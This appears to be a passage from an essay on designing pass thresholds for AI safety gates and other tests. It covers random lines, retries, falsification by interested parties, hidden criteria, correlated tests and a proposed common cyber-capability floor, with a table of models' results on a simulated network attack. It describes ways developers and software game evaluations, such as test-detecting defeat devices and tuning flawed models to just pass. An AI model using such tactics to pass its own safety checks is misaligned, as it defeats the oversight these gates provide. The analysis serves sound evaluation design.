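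Drawing the pass line at random from a wide range makes decisions less fair and less predictable. Suppose the true requirement is 80 and the line is drawn from between 75 and 85. A candidate who scores 78 then passes 30% of the time, and one who scores 82 fails 30% of the time. Drawing the line from between 80 and 90 instead stops every candidate below 80, but it also fails the candidate at 82 80% of the time.

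**Scoring by an interested party.** The typical sign is a break in the party's own scores that disappears when someone else scores the same work. Outside marking removed the break in New York, and independent pay and checks greatly reduced false reports in Gujarat. Outsiders cost money and need access, and they can still get the wrong answer if they repeat the same test. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) gives car emissions as an example. American carmakers run most official tests at their own facilities, and the regulator audits the data and retests some vehicles. Some cars contained "defeat devices", software that cut emissions during a test and let them rise afterwards. An outsider running the standard test would have recorded the same low reading as the manufacturer.

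Free retries leave a break in the final scores at the pass line, but the histogram of all attempts stays smooth. A regulator can limit the number of retries or charge for each one. If the pass line is 80, passing is worth 5 units to the developer, and scores have a standard error of 2 points, a candidate whose true score is 78 has a 16% chance of passing, so another attempt is worth 0.8 units. For a candidate whose true score is 82, it is worth 4.2 units. A fee of 2.5 units, half the value of passing, would discourage retries only for candidates whose true score is below 80.

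This assumes that developers know their candidates' true scores and all value passing equally. The fee has the least effect on developers with the most to gain from passing. A developer that values passing at 50 units would pay the same fee for a 5% chance of passing, and so would keep retrying a candidate with a true score of 77.

When a developer chooses the pass line after seeing the results, the scores need not bunch at any value. Setting each line just beyond the latest result produces a series of small margins even from a smooth set of scores, and setting it further away produces comfortable margins. To detect either practice, a reviewer needs a dated record of every line and every change to it, such as the change to Anthropic's virology threshold.

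The obvious remedy for bunching is to set the pass line in advance. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, proposes that developers write the acceptance test for each new capability before building it. The tests must also catch deliberately broken versions of the system, to show that they can detect failure. A safety gate could do the same by including a few candidates with known faults. Soni reports that the core safety rules of his own software stayed unchanged through six further releases while its test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. But he designed the software, the rules and the tests, so this shows that the method is workable but doesn't show whether it would restrain a developer eager to release.

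A line fixed in advance can also become outdated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this problem for legal thresholds based on the computation used to train a model. As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach the same capability with less computation and stay below the threshold. They can also let a finished model compute for longer on each answer, or adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation.

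Regular revisions help if each new pass line applies only to later candidates. Soni's software follows a stricter rule, under which it can tighten its own policy automatically but a person must approve any loosening. A gate could require an outsider's approval before a developer relaxes a line, though this would make it slower to correct lines that turned out too strict.

### When bunching means that the gate works

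Some bunching is what a regulator should hope for. Suppose a bridge has a limit of 40 tonnes, and most lorries that cross it weigh between 39 and 40. The hauliers have loaded as much as the rule allows. Their loads are not evidence that the limit is faulty, and a regulator who objected to them would in effect be asking for a lower limit. A developer that improves a model until it meets a safety requirement can defend a score just above the pass line on the same grounds.

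The defence succeeds if three things are true:

- **The score measures what matters.** If the scales weighed only the front axle, hauliers could shift the load to the back.
- **The error is small.** With a standard error of 20 kilograms, a lorry recorded at 39.9 tonnes is almost certainly within the limit. With a standard error of 2 tonnes, it has about a 48% chance of being over.
- **The line is where the risk becomes acceptable.** If the bridge is safe only up to 38 tonnes, most of these lorries are too heavy even though they all obey the rule.

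A histogram of scores cannot establish any of the three. But bunching makes mistakes about them more serious, because it puts so many candidates right at the line. Suppose the requirement in the sixty cycles should have been 82. A flat distribution would have had 8.5 cycles at 80 and 81, but the record has 19, so the two-point mistake releases more than twice as many substandard candidates as it would without bunching. A regulator that sees bunching therefore has more to gain from checking whether the line is in the right place.

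### Setting the line against falsification

A regulator can sometimes exploit developers' incentive to falsify test results. Perez-Richet and Skreta consider a regulator who wants to approve every candidate above a true standard, when developers can secretly pay to raise their candidates' recorded scores. If falsifying is expensive enough, the best test sets an *operational* pass line above the true standard, so that raising a candidate's score from the standard to the line would cost exactly as much as passing is worth.

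If the true standard is 80, each added point takes 1 unit of effort, and passing is worth 5 units, the operational line is 85. Raising a candidate from 79 to 85 would take 6 units, more than passing is worth, so its developer does not try. Raising one from 82 takes only 3, so its developer does the work and the candidate passes. The candidates that pass are exactly those that meet the true standard.

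Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification*. Every pass is deserved, even though the scores are false and their bunching at exactly 85, with a gap below it, looks like strong evidence of gaming. The operational line is stricter than the requirement, like a guard band, but using more test questions would not reduce the margin, because it allows for deliberate effort to raise scores rather than chance error.

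If ten good candidates had unfalsified scores spread evenly between 80 and 85, their developers would spend about 25 units in total on falsification, just to reach scores that everyone knows are inflated. Stopping them from falsifying would not help, because their candidates would then fail.

The design also needs room at the top of the scale. Suppose the true standard is 98 and the highest possible score is 100. A candidate at 97 can reach 100 for 3 units, less than the 5 that passing is worth. The best test then gives candidates just below the standard some chance of passing honestly. A candidate at 97 passes 40% of the time without falsifying. That chance is worth 2 units on average, the same as its developer would gain by falsifying the score (5 minus 3). Candidates at 96 pass 20% of the time, and those at 95 or below never do. This result assumes that lowering a score takes fewer units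 than raising it.

If falsifying is even easier, the test must also fail some good candidates at random. If it takes no effort, the results carry no information, and the regulator needs a way to detect falsification and discount the scores accordingly. Software that recognizes a test comes close to this case, because reusing it takes almost no effort once someone has written it.

The main practical difficulty is that the regulator must know how much it costs to falsify a score and how much passing is worth to each developer. If one developer values passing at 10 units instead of 5, it can profitably raise candidates' scores from just above 75 to the pass line at 85. As with retry fees, the false passes come from the developers that value passing most.

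### Hiding part of the criteria

A regulator can make it harder to predict what will count, instead of raising the line. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service exams in 1830, arguing that candidates who don't know which part of a subject will come up must study all of it. Critics of performance targets in England's National Health Service made a similar proposal in 2004.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this helps. In their model, an employer needs two tasks done, and only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer publishes simple pay formulas with a fixed rate for each task, it cannot get every worker to do both. It can instead announce two formulas, one paying more for the first task and the other for the second, and toss a coin to choose between them after the work is done. A cautious worker then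 does some of each task as insurance.

Hidden criteria expose the worker to more risk, so the employer must pay more. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published formula is better if the employer already knows which task is easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort. Hidden criteria can be better when the worker only slightly prefers one task, because a little uncertainty is then enough to make the worker balance effort across tasks.

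Safety gates probably can't rely on risk aversion as much as exams can, because a company with many releases can treat one failure as an ordinary cost, while a student may have only one exam. Hiding the choice of test can still lead a company to prepare for every test if the preparation costs little enough. Suppose a gate will use one of two tests, chosen at random after development. Passing is worth 5 units, and preparing costs 1 unit for the first test and 2 for the second. The company gains 2 units by preparing for both tests and an average of 1.5 by preparing only for the first, so it prepares for both. If preparing for the second test costs 3 units instead, preparing for both gains only 1 unit, so the company prepares only for the first.

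Running both tests would remove the gamble, so keeping the choice of test secret is most useful when a regulator cannot run every test. Ederer and colleagues make the same point about employers who can measure only one task. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) finds that randomization has no value in its model, so the benefit depends on the setting.

If the release criteria are hidden, a developer cannot judge beforehand whether a model is ready. Outsiders cannot check whether the regulator applied the same pass line to everyone or chose it after seeing the results, which makes release decisions harder to challenge. As a compromise, the regulator could publish the requirement but keep the questions secret, and deposit the exact test with an auditor before anyone takes it.

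Vague wording is another way to make a threshold unpredictable. Ederer and colleagues cite the view that courts often prefer vague standards because they are harder to exploit than precise rules. This advantage depends on the court being independent. When a company interprets its own vaguely worded threshold, the vagueness gives it more freedom.

*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models repeated testing. An employer keeps a worker on probation and chooses at each moment whether to hire, fire or keep testing. A bad worker can see the test and pay to fake the result. To deter this, the employer has to limit how intensively it tests. An employer who can commit to a plan does best to keep the test constant throughout probation, even when almost certain about the worker. If the same is true of a safety gate, a long run of passes is no reason to relax the test.

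### The price of a stricter AI gate

AI developers may respond to doubtful passes by adding more tests and requiring a model to pass them all. Pollanen calculates the effects of this. In his main example, a flawed model has a 30% chance of passing any one test and a good model has a 95% chance. There are 100 flawed models for every good one, and 99% of the models that pass the gate must be good.

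If the tests err independently, eight are enough. A flawed model has a 0.3⁸ chance of passing all eight, or about 1 in 15,000, and a good one has a 0.95⁸ chance, or 66%. But tests often miss the same flaws. Pollanen measures this by *latent correlation*, the tendency of equally acceptable models to do well or badly on all tests together.

| Latent correlation | Tests needed | Good models that pass |
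|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | under 10% |

Letting a model fail a few tests can keep many good models from being rejected, but only if the correlation between tests is low. With 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes meets the target and keeps almost every good model. At a correlation of 0.1, a model must pass 19 of the 20, and 74% of the good ones do. At 0.3, even requiring all 20 does not meet the target. Looking for tests with different weaknesses is therefore more useful than adding similar ones.

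Underestimating the correlation can lead a team to release more bad models than it expects. Pollanen describes a team that puts 500 versions of a model through 12 tests and assumes a correlation of 0.2. It expects 0.4 false releases and expects 94% of the released models to be good. If the correlation is 0.4, it should expect 4.3 false releases, and 62% of the released models would be good.

These figures come from a mathematical model, not from real gates. A developer can avoid relying on the model's assumptions by trying its gate on candidates already known to be good or flawed, as long as it fixes the tests, the pass lines and a shortlist of possible gates without looking at those results. For the 99% target, Pollanen estimates that this would take about 221,000 to 682,000 flawed candidates.

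The calculation also leaves out the developer's response to the tests. If the developer tunes flawed models until they have a 50% chance of passing each test instead of 30%, the share of released models that are good falls from 99% to about 63% for the gate with eight independent tests. More tests also give the developer more pass lines to aim at.

### A common threshold for AI companies

AI companies still set most of their own safety thresholds and often check them with private tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum, or floor, and a shared way of measuring it. Companies could set stricter thresholds but not weaker ones.

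They give an example from April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute and others have tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps to complete:

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as having "High" cyber capability and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anterola and colleagues report that it did not trigger any step in Anthropic's safety policy, which had no cyber threshold. Their proposal would have required stronger safeguards for both models.

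The lowest proposed floor applies to any model whose rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the rate is above zero. This requirement is meant to prevent one lucky result from deciding the matter. The test setup and the amount of computation are fixed, because models succeed more often with more computation.

That safeguard doesn't work as intended. A single success in ten attempts gives a 95% interval with a lower bound of about 0.25%, so one success always triggers the floor. It may be right to act on one success for a dangerous capability, but the interval adds no protection against chance.

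The number of attempts matters much more. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 87% chance in forty. Even a model with a true rate of 26% would record no success in ten attempts about 5% of the time. Anterola and colleagues would require developers to fix the number of attempts beforehand. But a common floor also needs the same number of attempts for every developer, or a developer could improve its chances of staying below the line by planning fewer.

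A shared floor would stop a company from quietly moving its own line after a bad result, and a shared test would let outsiders check the score. The shared floor would also give every company the same published target. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had the same average number of steps but very different success rates, so that average may not be a useful margin for spotting models that stop just short.

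The proposal does not settle whether the risk becomes acceptable at the floor. Anterola and colleagues estimate the yearly harm from giving the public access to such a model, but they chose many of the inputs themselves and say that the lowest floor does not depend on the estimate. They justify that floor by the change from no complete attacks to some. This change can be measured clearly, but a floor set there may be too strict or too lenient. They also propose higher floors for finding software flaws and for attacking well-defended targets.

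The other two areas are at different stages. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues could not yet set a usable floor because they found no test that covers the whole path to an attack, has been independently validated and still leaves room for higher scores. For AI systems that automate AI research, they would look for a break in the trend of AI progress instead of a fixed score, though somebody must still decide how large a break must be to count.

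Anterola and colleagues describe the cyber floor as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable". California's law on advanced AI penalizes a developer that fails to follow its own safety framework, but not one that misses a common floor. Enforcing the floor would require a body that can impose penalties and demand audits, including audits of how well a company restricts access to a model that has crossed the line.
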